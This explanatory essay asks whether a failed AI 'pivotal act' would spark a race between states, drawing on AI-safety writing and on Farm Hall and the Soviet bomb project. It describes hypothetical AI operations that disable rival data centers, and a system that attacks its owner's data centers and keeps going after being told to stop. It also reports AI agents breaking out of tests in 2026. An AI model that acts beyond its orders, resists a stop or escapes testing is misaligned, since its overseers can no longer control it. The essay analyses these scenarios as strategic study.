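# Would a failed attempt at decisive action with AI set off a race between states?

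## The argument that a failed attempt would start a race

Some AI safety researchers expect companies to build systems far more capable than any human, and fear that a single badly made one could end human civilization. If they are right, the danger would remain even after a careful developer built a safe system, because a careless developer may be a few months behind. One proposal is for the first developer to use its system to stop all the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named such a step a "pivotal act".

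If an attempt at decisive action with AI failed and the failure became public, governments would know that somebody had tried to use AI to settle the future of the world. Some might conclude that AI can give its owner an unbeatable lead, spend heavily to get it before their rivals do, and take over the companies that build it. The attempt would then have started the race it was meant to end. Nobody can test this argument directly, but it breaks down into steps, and there is historical evidence on most of them.

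### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky first defined a "pivotal act" very broadly, as an action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later", and warned readers against stretching the term. But according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, it caught on from about 2020 among people who had mostly guessed its meaning from context. An act can fit Yudkowsky's definition without being hostile. One of his examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times human speed, so that they have time to finish the safety research. In most later discussion, though, a pivotal act is a single action, taken with a very capable AI, that permanently changes the world's course, usually by preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI.

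The best-known example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs" (GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run large AI systems). It comes from Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, so anyone who plans one is planning something drastic. Preventing every other group on Earth from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, takes a system too powerful to be safe through weakness alone. If a mild action were enough, people could take it today without waiting for AI.

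Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agreed with this but drew the opposite lesson. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argued that the intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm before anyone acts on it. If a laboratory plans to burn everyone's GPUs, other laboratories will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, which gives them a reason to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own. The laboratory must also hire people willing to violate property law and state borders, and its chief executive may start to wonder when they will turn on their employer. Critch preferred a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example was a far more secure internet, with a network of devices that would physically shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

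Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the shutdown devices, and what they would do to a country that refused to have its computers monitored. These are fair questions, and Critch had not promised that humanity would manage the coordination. But the reply does not address Critch's point about fear. A rival who hears of a plan to burn all GPUs has good reason to hurry, whatever one thinks of the alternative.

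Critch wrote mainly about laboratories and intentions. The argument about failed attempts replaces the rival laboratories with governments and adds some evidence of what the AI can do.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The governments would be racing for what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for complete world domination. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale connects this with another of Bostrom's ideas, the "singleton", a permanent world government with a single decision-making agency, which whoever holds the advantage could set up. Pimpale then proposes a narrower test, under which an actor has the advantage if it has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to halt everyone else's progress toward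 stronger technology while continuing its own. By that test, burning all GPUs is a use of a decisive strategic advantage, and a failed attempt means the actor did not have one.

Even the best-known historical candidate is disputed. In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in the first year of its nuclear monopoly by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its industry, in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it. Katja Grace, who ran the group, added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world. She said a small group would have found it hard to do the same, which is relevant to any company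 that hopes to act alone.

Many people doubt that AI could produce a decisive strategic advantage at all. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, summarizes their case and disputes it. They argue that progress is gradual and comes from many projects, that trade and theft spread it, and that coalitions form against the leader. Pimpale adds that developing a wonder weapon requires physical experiments as well as intelligence, and that the state attacked may still have a few nuclear missiles to fire back.

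However, governments need only believe in the advantage to start a race, and some influential people already do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Experts and government officials regularly make the nuclear comparison, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. So news of a failed attempt could greatly change the views only of officials who had thought the whole thing was hype, because the others would already be convinced.

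### Three ways to fail

What a foreign government learns from a failed attempt depends on how far the attempt got.

An **exposed plan** is revealed before anyone carries it out. For example, the leaders of a company might plan to have their best AI system disable every competitor's data centers, and an employee might give the plan to a newspaper before anyone orders the attack. Foreign governments would learn that people who know the system well thought the plan might work, but not whether it would have.

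In an **early breakdown**, the operation starts but soon stops. The company gives the order, and its system puts two small facilities out of action. The system then makes a mistake, somebody notices, and by evening the other companies have disconnected their machines from the network. This leaves physical evidence, but most of it shows that the operation failed.

A **near miss** is a failed attempt that comes visibly close to succeeding. For example, nine in ten of the competitors' data centers might go offline for a week, until engineers restore them. The operation has still failed, since the competitors are training new systems a month later. But after that week, few officials would still think AI is mostly good for writing emails.

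In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, the American nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie distinguished displays that convey a state's intention from displays that convey its capability, and thought that the latter usually avoid the political risks of the former. He was writing about deliberate displays, whereas a failed pivotal act would be an unintended one. An exposed plan conveys almost nothing except intention. A near miss conveys a capability and also proves that its owner was willing to use it on others, so Brodie's reassurance about displays of capability does not apply to it.

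Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work even when everyone knows about them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while rivals are unaware of them. A surprise attack on data centers would be the second kind. After a public failure, defenders can close the holes that the attacker used, so the attempt may destroy one capability while spreading the belief that others like it exist.

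### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The operation becomes known outside the organization that ran it.
2. Governments attribute it to AI, and not just to skilled hackers or spies.
3. They infer that AI can be decisive.
4. They come to believe that they, or a rival, could obtain the same capability.
5. They race to get it first.
6. They take control of the AI companies in their own countries.

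Any of the six steps can fail, and their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole chain only about 26 percent (0.8⁶). At 90 percent a step, the figure is 53 percent. So a chain of likely steps can still lead to an unlikely conclusion. But some of the outcomes could also come about in other ways. For example, a government might seize an AI company because it fears the company, even if it has no wish to race.

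The operation might never come to light (step 1). The attacker will want to hide it, and the victim may prefer not to reveal a weakness. Attribution (step 2) is no easier, since a disabled data center looks at first like the result of any other cyberattack. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, is relevant to both problems because it was covert and outsiders discovered it. The AI-assisted hacking of 2025 and 2026 is relevant to attribution in particular.

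The inference that AI can be decisive (step 3) is the most doubtful, because officials could also reasonably conclude from a failure that the technology does not work. Germany's large gas attack of April 1915 and Britain's first use of tanks in September 1916 are useful tests, because both were surprise attacks with new weapons that fell well short of winning the war. Governments' reactions in 2026 to Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos are a different kind of test, because officials had to judge a capability that nobody had used decisively.

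A convinced government need not race (step 5). It could instead improve its defenses or seek a treaty, for example. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might motivate a race to superintelligence also make that race extremely dangerous. The Soviet response to Hiroshima and the American response to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, are the standard evidence that states do race. The reactions in 2026, when AI agents broke out of tests, are the most recent evidence of how frightened governments behave. State control (step 6) depends on each country's law and politics, and on whether officials think they could run an AI company better than its present owners.

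That leaves the question of who could obtain the capability (step 4), on which there is a developed theory.

### Who could imitate

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a Pentagon official under President Biden, studied how new ways of fighting spread between states. According to a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) defines the "demonstration point" of a major military innovation as the first time that "the potential of its full capabilities is reasonably known" to other states through the first user's actions. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. The demonstration effect, the change in other actors' beliefs and conduct when they see a capability in use, starts at this point.

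Horowitz does not assume that every state then races. A state can try to adopt the innovation, counter it, ally with or against the first user, or stay neutral. Its choice depends heavily on how much money and organizational capital the innovation requires. The main financial factor is the price of each unit. Organizational capital is Horowitz's term for a military's ability to change its doctrine, training and habits. He expects it to be scarcer in old organizations, those that spend little on experiments, and those with a narrow idea of their job. The four cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* differ in both requirements. The account of who followed comes from Chavez's review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

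| Innovation | Money needed | Organizational change needed | Who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Very few; most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | A small number of states, with more able to follow as costs fell; many capable states relied on the United States instead |
| Battleships | Medium | Medium | Newer naval powers such as Germany, which gained on Britain |
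| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda, but not older groups such as the Provisional IRA |

It is unclear where AI belongs in this table. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared it with electricity and the combustion engine and found reasons why it might spread slowly or quickly. Training an advanced system takes costly hardware, which keeps many countries out, but the finished system is software and takes much less computing power to run. Technologies with a commercial market, such as railways, also spread faster than purely military ones, such as stealth. Horowitz was writing about narrow systems that each do one task. Today's systems are far more general, but the cost of training still slows their spread and the ease of copying still speeds it. Another article from the Modern War Institute argues that AI spreads fast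 because states cannot intercept chips as they intercept fissile material, and because the leading laboratories publish detailed reports on their methods.

A military that wants AI throughout its forces faces serious organizational obstacles. In ChinaTalk's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz recalled that shifting 0.05 percent of the US defense budget toward cheap autonomous weapons took more than forty briefings to Congress. Some of these obstacles are worthwhile. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the Pentagon to modernize its testing and oversight of AI and warns against gutting them. But a government that only wanted to copy one covert operation could skip most of this, because it would need just one very strong system and a small staff. In that respect, the capability for a pivotal act is more like a nuclear bomb than an aircraft carrier, because it is hard to get but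 comparatively easy to use. If so, only the few states with leading AI companies of their own, plus any that steal a finished system, could imitate the act soon.

The Yale reviewer objects that Horowitz's theory explains which states can adopt an innovation but neglects which states want to. North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea gave up its program under American protection. The reviewer also says organizational capital is so loosely defined that one can end up inferring it from success. In a discussion hosted by H-Diplo/ISSF, other scholars reported that Horowitz's statistics on 233 terrorist groups no longer support the theory once they correct his research design, although they agree that organization matters. For AI, the objection about motivation matters more, because a near miss would frighten governments into finding money they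 previously lacked.

A more basic difficulty is that a failed attempt does not fit the definition of a demonstration point, which requires that other states get a reasonable idea of the innovation's *full* capabilities. A failure shows at most part of them, so observers have to guess the rest and may overestimate or underestimate them. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it more effective than it is, and later "trust gaps", when they think it less effective. Observers could see the same failed operation as proof of a superweapon in a hype period and as an embarrassing stunt in a trust gap.

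Failure may also weaken the motive to race. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that those who expect a state to attack a rival on the verge of AGI have to assume that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. He doubted that assumption. Rivals who survived a failed operation would have some reason to doubt it too, since someone had reached AGI first and had not won.

Hiroshima and Sputnik were both successes, so neither Moscow in 1945 nor Washington in 1957 had to ask whether the new technology worked. The two cases can show how governments imitate and race once they are convinced, but not whether a failure would convince them. Only cases in which something new fell short, or was discovered before it had achieved its purpose, can help answer that question.

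## What a failed operation would prove to a government watching it

How much a failed operation should change a government's mind depends on what officials believed beforehand, and on how likely the event would have been if AI were less powerful than they feared. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two. In words: multiply the probability of a hypothesis by the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of seeing the evidence. Let H be the hypothesis "AI of this class can confer decisive advantage", and let E be the event that the government observes. Then

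P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the government's belief in H before the event, and P(H | E) is its belief afterwards. The event multiplies the odds on H by the ratio of two likelihoods, P(E | H) to P(E | not H). An event that is ten times as likely if H is true as if it is false raises the odds tenfold, and one that is equally likely either way leaves them unchanged.

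### How far a failure should change a belief

Take a government that gives H a 20 percent chance and then watches a near miss, with nine in ten of the competitors' data centers offline for a week. Suppose that an attempt would get this far 30 percent of the time if H is true, but only 3 percent of the time if H is false. (All the numbers in these examples are invented.) The new belief is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.084 ≈ 0.71

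An early breakdown instead lowers a government's belief in H, because weak systems break down early more often than strong ones. If the chance of an early breakdown is 30 percent when H is true and 60 percent when it is false, the same government's belief falls to 0.06 / 0.54, or about 0.11. The table also includes governments that start out convinced or very skeptical.

| Belief before | What the government sees | Likelihood if H is true | Likelihood if H is false | Belief after |
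|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Near miss | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | Early breakdown | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | Near miss | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | Early breakdown | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | Near miss | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

An early breakdown should lower a government's belief in H, whereas the argument that a failure would start a race requires that belief to rise. Even a government that learned only that an attempt had failed should become more doubtful, because the attempt could have succeeded outright only if H were true. If 30 percent of attempts would succeed when H is true, the likelihood of a failure is 0.7 under H and 1 otherwise, so a belief of 0.20 falls to 0.15. The decision to make the attempt is separate evidence for H, though the operator may have been desperate or deluded. For belief to rise much, officials have to find out how close the operation came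 to succeeding.

A government that is already convinced changes its estimate little. A near miss raises it from 90 to 99 percent, and an early breakdown lowers it only to 82 percent. The extreme skeptic stays below 10 percent even after a near miss, which ought to be alarming. With these likelihoods, a near miss most affects a government that starts at about 24 percent, so the first example shows close to the largest shift possible.

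Officials who start with the same belief in H could also disagree about the evidence. An official who thinks data centers are fragile might say that a merely good hacking tool would get as far as the near miss 20 percent of the time. That official's belief in H would rise only from 0.20 to 0.27. Officials would probably argue most about this likelihood, the chance of seeing such an event when H is false, and nobody has the data to settle it.

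H also concerns only one class of AI. Officials who see this year's system fail can reasonably lower their opinion of current systems without expecting less of the next generation, particularly if each generation so far has been much stronger than the last. So an early failure might not reassure them for long.

### Capability and control

The failed operation would also give the government some evidence about whether an operator can make a system of this class do what it is told and nothing else. Suppose that the system in the near miss disabled the competitors' data centers, then attacked its owner's as well, and carried on after the order to stop. Officials would raise their estimate of AI's power but lower their estimate of anyone's chances of controlling it.

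Suppose the government initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to H and 0.6 to C, and treats the two as independent. The probability it assigns to AI offering a *usable* decisive advantage is then 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The near miss raises H to 0.71. If an operator would lose control in 10 percent of such operations when C is true and 50 percent when it is false, the loss of control lowers C to 0.23. The product is then about 0.16, so the government thinks AI is far more dangerous than it did before, but hardly more useful. If the system had remained under control throughout, C would have risen to 0.73 and the product to 0.52.

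So the same outage could leave a government at 16 percent or at 52 percent, depending on something outsiders would find hard to observe. What the government did next would depend on what it stood to gain or lose by racing. Officials who wanted such a weapon could also blame the failure on careless engineers at the company and decide that their own would do better. AI agents broke out of tests in 2026, which gave governments some evidence about how well AI can be controlled before any attempt at a pivotal act.

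### What would blur the signal

These calculations assume that the government knows AI was used. It might know only that the data centers had gone offline. Suppose there was also a 10 percent chance that skilled hackers would cause the same outage without AI, whether or not H is true. That raises both likelihoods by 0.10, to 0.40 and 0.13. The near miss then raises the government's belief in H from 0.20 to about 0.43, instead of 0.71.

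Even if investigators established that an AI system took part, they might not know how much humans had contributed. The company's engineers might have spent months choosing targets and preparing the break-ins, leaving the system only the last hour's work, or the system might have planned everything, and the outage would look the same from outside. The engineers' account would not settle how much the system did, because they might exaggerate its role to impress investors or their own role to calm regulators.

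Officials also know that AI companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. If a company would call its system world-changing whether or not it was, the claim is not evidence either way and should not change anyone's mind. Secrecy hides evidence, but a government can also draw conclusions from the secrecy itself. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Information Hazards* that clumsy efforts to hide an idea can backfire, because a rival who notices them may conclude that the idea is worth having. Similarly, a government that learned that the victims had classified their damage reports might imagine something worse than the reports contained.

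Allied scientists faced several of these difficulties in the Second World War, when they tried to judge the German nuclear project from outside. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes a letter of March 1944 in which Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, discussed a newly published German paper on uranium. Taken at face value, the German paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that they might be feigning ignorance. In Britain, the physicist Rudolf Peierls had read the German journals during the first years of the war and found them reassuring.

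Peierls was right. Germany never had a large bomb program, and Popp and colleagues argue that it never started one. By 1944, though, the American project had too much momentum to stop on evidence of this kind. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States funding the bomb without credible reports of the German project. If he is right, fear of a German program that was small at most helped to start the American one.

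### Disbelief at Farm Hall

The Germans received a much clearer signal, and at first they rejected it. From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. They included Otto Hahn, whose experiments had revealed nuclear fission in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, the most prestigious physicist in the German project. The chemist Paul Harteck, also held there, had written to the German army in April 1939 that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage", as Amand Lucas recounts in Europhysics News (2007). Harteck, at least, already believed that a bomb would be decisive, but the group doubted that anybody could build one during the war.

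Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the British officer in charge told Hahn the BBC had announced that an atomic bomb had been dropped. Heisenberg said at dinner that he did not believe a word of it, according to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. In the excerpts that Bernstein and Cassidy published in *Bomb Apologetics*, he asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. Since it had not, he concluded that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms, and suggested that some American "dilettante" was bluffing. In a longer version that Bernstein edited for The New York Review of Books, Heisenberg also proposed that it was a chemical bomb with a greatly accelerated reaction. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist close to Heisenberg, noticed that the reported force of 20,000 tons of high explosive matched what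 fission would produce, but he too doubted that uranium was involved.

The physicists thought a wartime bomb so improbable that a bluff seemed more likely. They had worked on uranium for five years and concluded that nobody could finish a bomb in time. Gottstein (2016), a former colleague defending Heisenberg in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, says that by 1941 Heisenberg considered a bomb beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies' too. Walker attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone.

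The German government had already relied on this judgment. According to the GHDI transcript, Heisenberg recalled that about a year earlier someone from the German Foreign Office had told him the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. When asked whether this was possible, he had replied, "with complete conviction", that it was not. A government that asks its own experts about a rival's AI might get a similar answer, especially if those experts have tried to build something like it and failed.

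The physicists' disbelief lasted about three hours, until an official broadcast at nine o'clock that evening convinced them. A failed AI operation would leave no destroyed city as proof, and probably no official broadcast would confirm it.

### Existence proof and recipe

Once the physicists accepted the news, they knew that an atomic bomb was possible, but nobody had told them how to build one. Bostrom distinguishes these two kinds of knowledge in his typology of information hazards, his term for risks that arise from the spread of true information. Specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, create a "data hazard". A general idea can create an "idea hazard" even without details, and he notes that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible can make it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. An "attention hazard" arises when somebody draws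 attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public, because there are countless ways of doing harm and an adversary benefits from knowing which ones are worth pursuing.

In Bostrom's typology of information hazards, a near miss with AI would create an idea hazard, because other governments would learn that an AI system had reached a particular kind of target, and an attention hazard, because they would know where to look. A thief who copied the system would also have the data. The typology deliberately leaves out false information, but governments that wrongly concluded from a near miss that AI could be decisive might race just as hard.

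Farm Hall gives some idea of what experts can work out once they know that something is possible. On that first evening, the physicist Karl Wirtz bet that the Americans had separated the explosive form of uranium, uranium-235, by diffusion, while Harteck suggested huge numbers of mass spectrographs, which sort atoms by weight. The Americans had used both methods. Harteck guessed that each machine might produce a milligram a day, and Heisenberg worked out that a hundred thousand would produce a hundred grams.

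Heisenberg did much worse on the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Bernstein and Cassidy reproduce the explanation he gave Hahn that night. To split about a kilogram of uranium-235, one neutron must become two, then four, and so on through some 80 doublings. Heisenberg thought a neutron traveled about 6 centimeters between collisions. After 80 steps in random directions, it would typically be about 54 centimeters (√80 × 6) from where it began, so he concluded that the bomb needed a ball of that radius, which he thought would weigh about a ton. As Bernstein and Cassidy point out, such a ball would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. The method was also wrong, because a chain reaction can grow even while many neutrons escape.

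On 14 August, Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture on the bomb with an entirely different calculation. He now put the critical radius at 6.2 centimeters, according to Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*. A solid uranium sphere of that size weighs about 19 kilograms, whereas eight days earlier his estimate had been in tons.

Historians and physicists have argued about those eight days since the transcripts became public in 1992. Rose (1999), in *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, held that Heisenberg had misunderstood the problem and really believed that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235. Europhysics News compares this alleged error with a British one from 1940, when Peierls and Otto Frisch calculated a critical mass of about one pound. Their figure was far too low, and Britain gave its project the highest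 priority because of it. On this account, the German overestimate and the British underestimate led the two governments to opposite decisions.

Meyer and Schwarz reply that Rose misread Heisenberg's report to the German army of 1939 and 1940. They find most of the necessary theory scattered through it, and think Heisenberg used the random steps only to simplify the explanation for Hahn, a chemist. Hahn's memory gives them some support, since he asked Heisenberg at dinner why Heisenberg used to say that 50 kilograms were needed. Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had done the proper calculation during the war, and call it absurd to suppose that he understood more than he told Hahn.

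Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, took a position between these in *The German Uranium Project* (2000). He concluded that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass because he had not worked on a bomb. In a passage that *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes, Bethe added that Heisenberg could have found the answer if he had tried. Writers also disagree about how good the second answer was. Physics World calls it very good, but Walker says it was still inaccurate.

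The transcripts may never settle the matter, and people on every side have found quotations that support their view. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the British transcribed only what they thought important and reused the recording disks, and that most of the text survives only in English translation.

If Rose was right, the news of Hiroshima helped Heisenberg correct in eight days a mistake that had lasted for years. Meyer and Schwarz's account implies that he already had the ideas he needed and the news only gave him a reason to combine them. Bethe's reading seems the most plausible. It fits the finding of Popp and colleagues that nobody in the German project had seriously worked on the physics of a bomb, although Frisch and Peierls had needed only a few days. An existence proof may therefore matter most because it persuades capable people that a problem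 is worth their time. But Heisenberg had a week of newspaper reports as well as the existence proof.

He was also still very far from a bomb. The American uranium plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, and Los Alamos employed some 2,500 people at its peak to turn the physics into weapons. At Farm Hall, Harteck said Germany could never have spared 56,000 workers, and the physicist Horst Korsching said cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible there. Even so, several of the prisoners thought Germany might have managed it under other conditions. Harteck thought it might have if the government had been prepared to sacrifice everything. Weizsäcker thought it might have if all the physicists had wanted Germany to win the war, but Hahn did not believe him.

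A government that watched an attempt at decisive action with AI narrowly fail would still be far from able to repeat it. It would know roughly how developers build such systems, but it would lack the finished system, the details of its training and perhaps the chips. It would also have weaker evidence that decisive action can work than a success would provide, because a near miss shows only that somebody came close.

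Later that night, Heisenberg wondered aloud what Stalin was thinking, and told Hahn that the Soviet physicists "can do it too". Hahn thought the Americans and British were far ahead of them in separating isotopes. Neither man knew how much Stalin would know about how to build the bomb from his spies and from the Smyth Report, the official American account of the project, which came out a few days later.

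## How the Soviet Union responded to Hiroshima

Hiroshima mainly changed how much Stalin was willing to spend on an atomic bomb. He had started a small bomb project almost three years earlier, and his spies had already sent him a great deal about the American one. After the bombing, he made the project the country's first priority, and the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. People who predict a state race over AI often cite this case because a government saw a rival use a new weapon and succeeded in copying it, but the Soviet project was already under way when the weapon was used.

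### A small project with good spies

The standard history is *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) by David Holloway of Stanford University, who retold much of it in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). He emphasizes how much Soviet physicists knew before they got help from spies. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton studied nuclear chain reactions from 1939, and in 1941 they estimated the critical mass for a bomb at 10 kilograms. They built on a published article by Rudolf Peierls, whose work in Britain led to a similarly low figure. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped their research before they could publish this result.

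That October, a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb could be built within a few years. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. According to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), Stalin did not believe that any bomb could be so powerful, and thought the first reports were a trick to draw scarce resources away from the war.

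In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist in the air force, wrote to Stalin that American and British journals no longer published anything on fission, and concluded that the work had become secret. Beria had signed a letter to Stalin about the British project in March. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a critical review of Holloway's book, credits Beria with alerting Stalin and disputes the assumption that Stalin made every important decision himself. Beria may only have passed on reports that he did not fully trust.

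On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a decree, reproduced in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942). It gave the Academy of Sciences until April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, became head of a new laboratory in Moscow. At the end of April 1944 it had 74 employees, of whom 25 were scientists. Kurchatov read the stolen British report and judged that very good physicists had written it. He later complained to Beria that the Soviet effort was "completely unsatisfactory" beside the foreign one, in *Letter from Igor V. Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria requesting additional support*. (The archive dates the letter to 1946, but its contents fit 1944.)

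By then Moscow also had a source inside Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team who supplied key information on plutonium and on the design of the plutonium bomb. Even so, in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer's explanation that Beria had suspected "disinformation" from the beginning and thought the enemy might be luring the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future.

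### Potsdam

In July 1945 Soviet intelligence told Beria that the Americans planned to test an atomic bomb on the 10th, but the test took place on the 16th. The National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945) contains the warning, which put the expected force at 5,000 tons of TNT, between a quarter and a third of the real figure. Stalin had probably seen the warning before he left for the Allied leaders' meeting at Potsdam, but Holloway finds no good evidence of when he learned that the test had succeeded.

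On 24 July President Truman walked over to Stalin, without his own interpreter, and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered him saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, the British politician Anthony Eden remembered him saying thank you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod. Truman wrote on the back of a photograph, now in the Harry S. Truman Library & Museum, that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about!"

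Three members of the Soviet delegation later recalled that Stalin had understood perfectly and had talked of speeding up the Soviet project. Gordin concludes from this in *How Much Did Stalin Know?* that Truman appears to have accelerated Soviet work on the bomb before Hiroshima. The evidence is thin, since it comes from memoirs, and one of the three, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, claimed to have taken part in a conversation where nobody else noticed him. The Atomic Heritage Foundation also writes that the regime stepped up its work immediately after Potsdam, but the council it gives as an example seems to be one that Stalin created in late August, after Hiroshima. If Stalin did give an order at Potsdam, it had little visible effect in the two weeks before Hiroshima.

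### The decree of 20 August

In Holloway's view, Hiroshima shocked Stalin. The bomb had destroyed a city and was more powerful than his intelligence service had predicted. He moved the Soviet attack on Japan forward by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him. Two weeks after the bombing, he signed the decree that turned the Soviet atomic research project into a crash program.

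The decree, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive), created a Special Committee of nine men under Beria. Only two, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists. The others included the head of state planning and Georgii Malenkov, one of the most powerful men in the Communist Party. A new directorate would run the laboratories and factories, and no outside body could interfere with it or ask what it was doing. The committee had ten days to propose which existing institutes and factories the directorate should take over. The decree also put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs and ordered him to get more.

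Kramer's *Documenting the Early Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* describes the committee's control over its own funds as almost unlimited. Kapitsa thought this was a mistake. In November 1945 he asked Stalin to release him from the committee, arguing that Beria's approach was "beyond our means" and that a methodical program would be quicker and cheaper. He also complained that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score.

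Stalin preferred Beria's approach. On 25 January 1946 he met Kurchatov at the Kremlin for an hour, and Kurchatov recorded the conversation in his *Notes on the discussion* (1946). Stalin wanted the work done "on a Russian scale", quickly and crudely, without looking for cheap methods. He said that Soviet scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived, and that the state could afford to give several thousand people country houses and cars. At the time, much of the country was in ruins, and the war had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens.

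### How much the project grew

The number of people is the best measure of the change, although the available figures cover different things.

| Date | People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 74 | Kurchatov's laboratory only |
| Early 1945 | About 1,000, perhaps fewer | The whole project, by Holloway's calculation |
| 1950 | Up to 460,000 | The whole project, as the CIA estimated it |
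| 1951 | Over 600,000 | The whole project, from official Soviet figures |

The 1951 total includes about 200,000 people mining uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 mining or prospecting in the Soviet Union, and more than 200,000 construction workers. It dates from two years after the first test, so it probably overstates the effort behind that test. But about 100,000 people worked in the weapons laboratory and the uranium and plutonium plants, about a hundred times as many as in the whole project in early 1945. Officials in Moscow produced these figures for their own use, so they are more reliable than the CIA's estimate.

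The financial cost is much harder to establish. The government paid for the project under the budget heading "Special Expenditures", and the project's main directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities. *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* adds that the new weapons laboratory at Sarov, the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos, could construct buildings without approved plans or estimates and pay whatever they cost.

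Forced labor also makes any total in rubles misleading. In a review, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (2004), Holloway writes that the industry employed hundreds of thousands of people in the late 1940s, counting construction workers, many of whom were prisoners. He does not count the prisoners separately. According to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the secret police set up special camps for the project, where they sent Soviet soldiers and civilians who had returned from German captivity.

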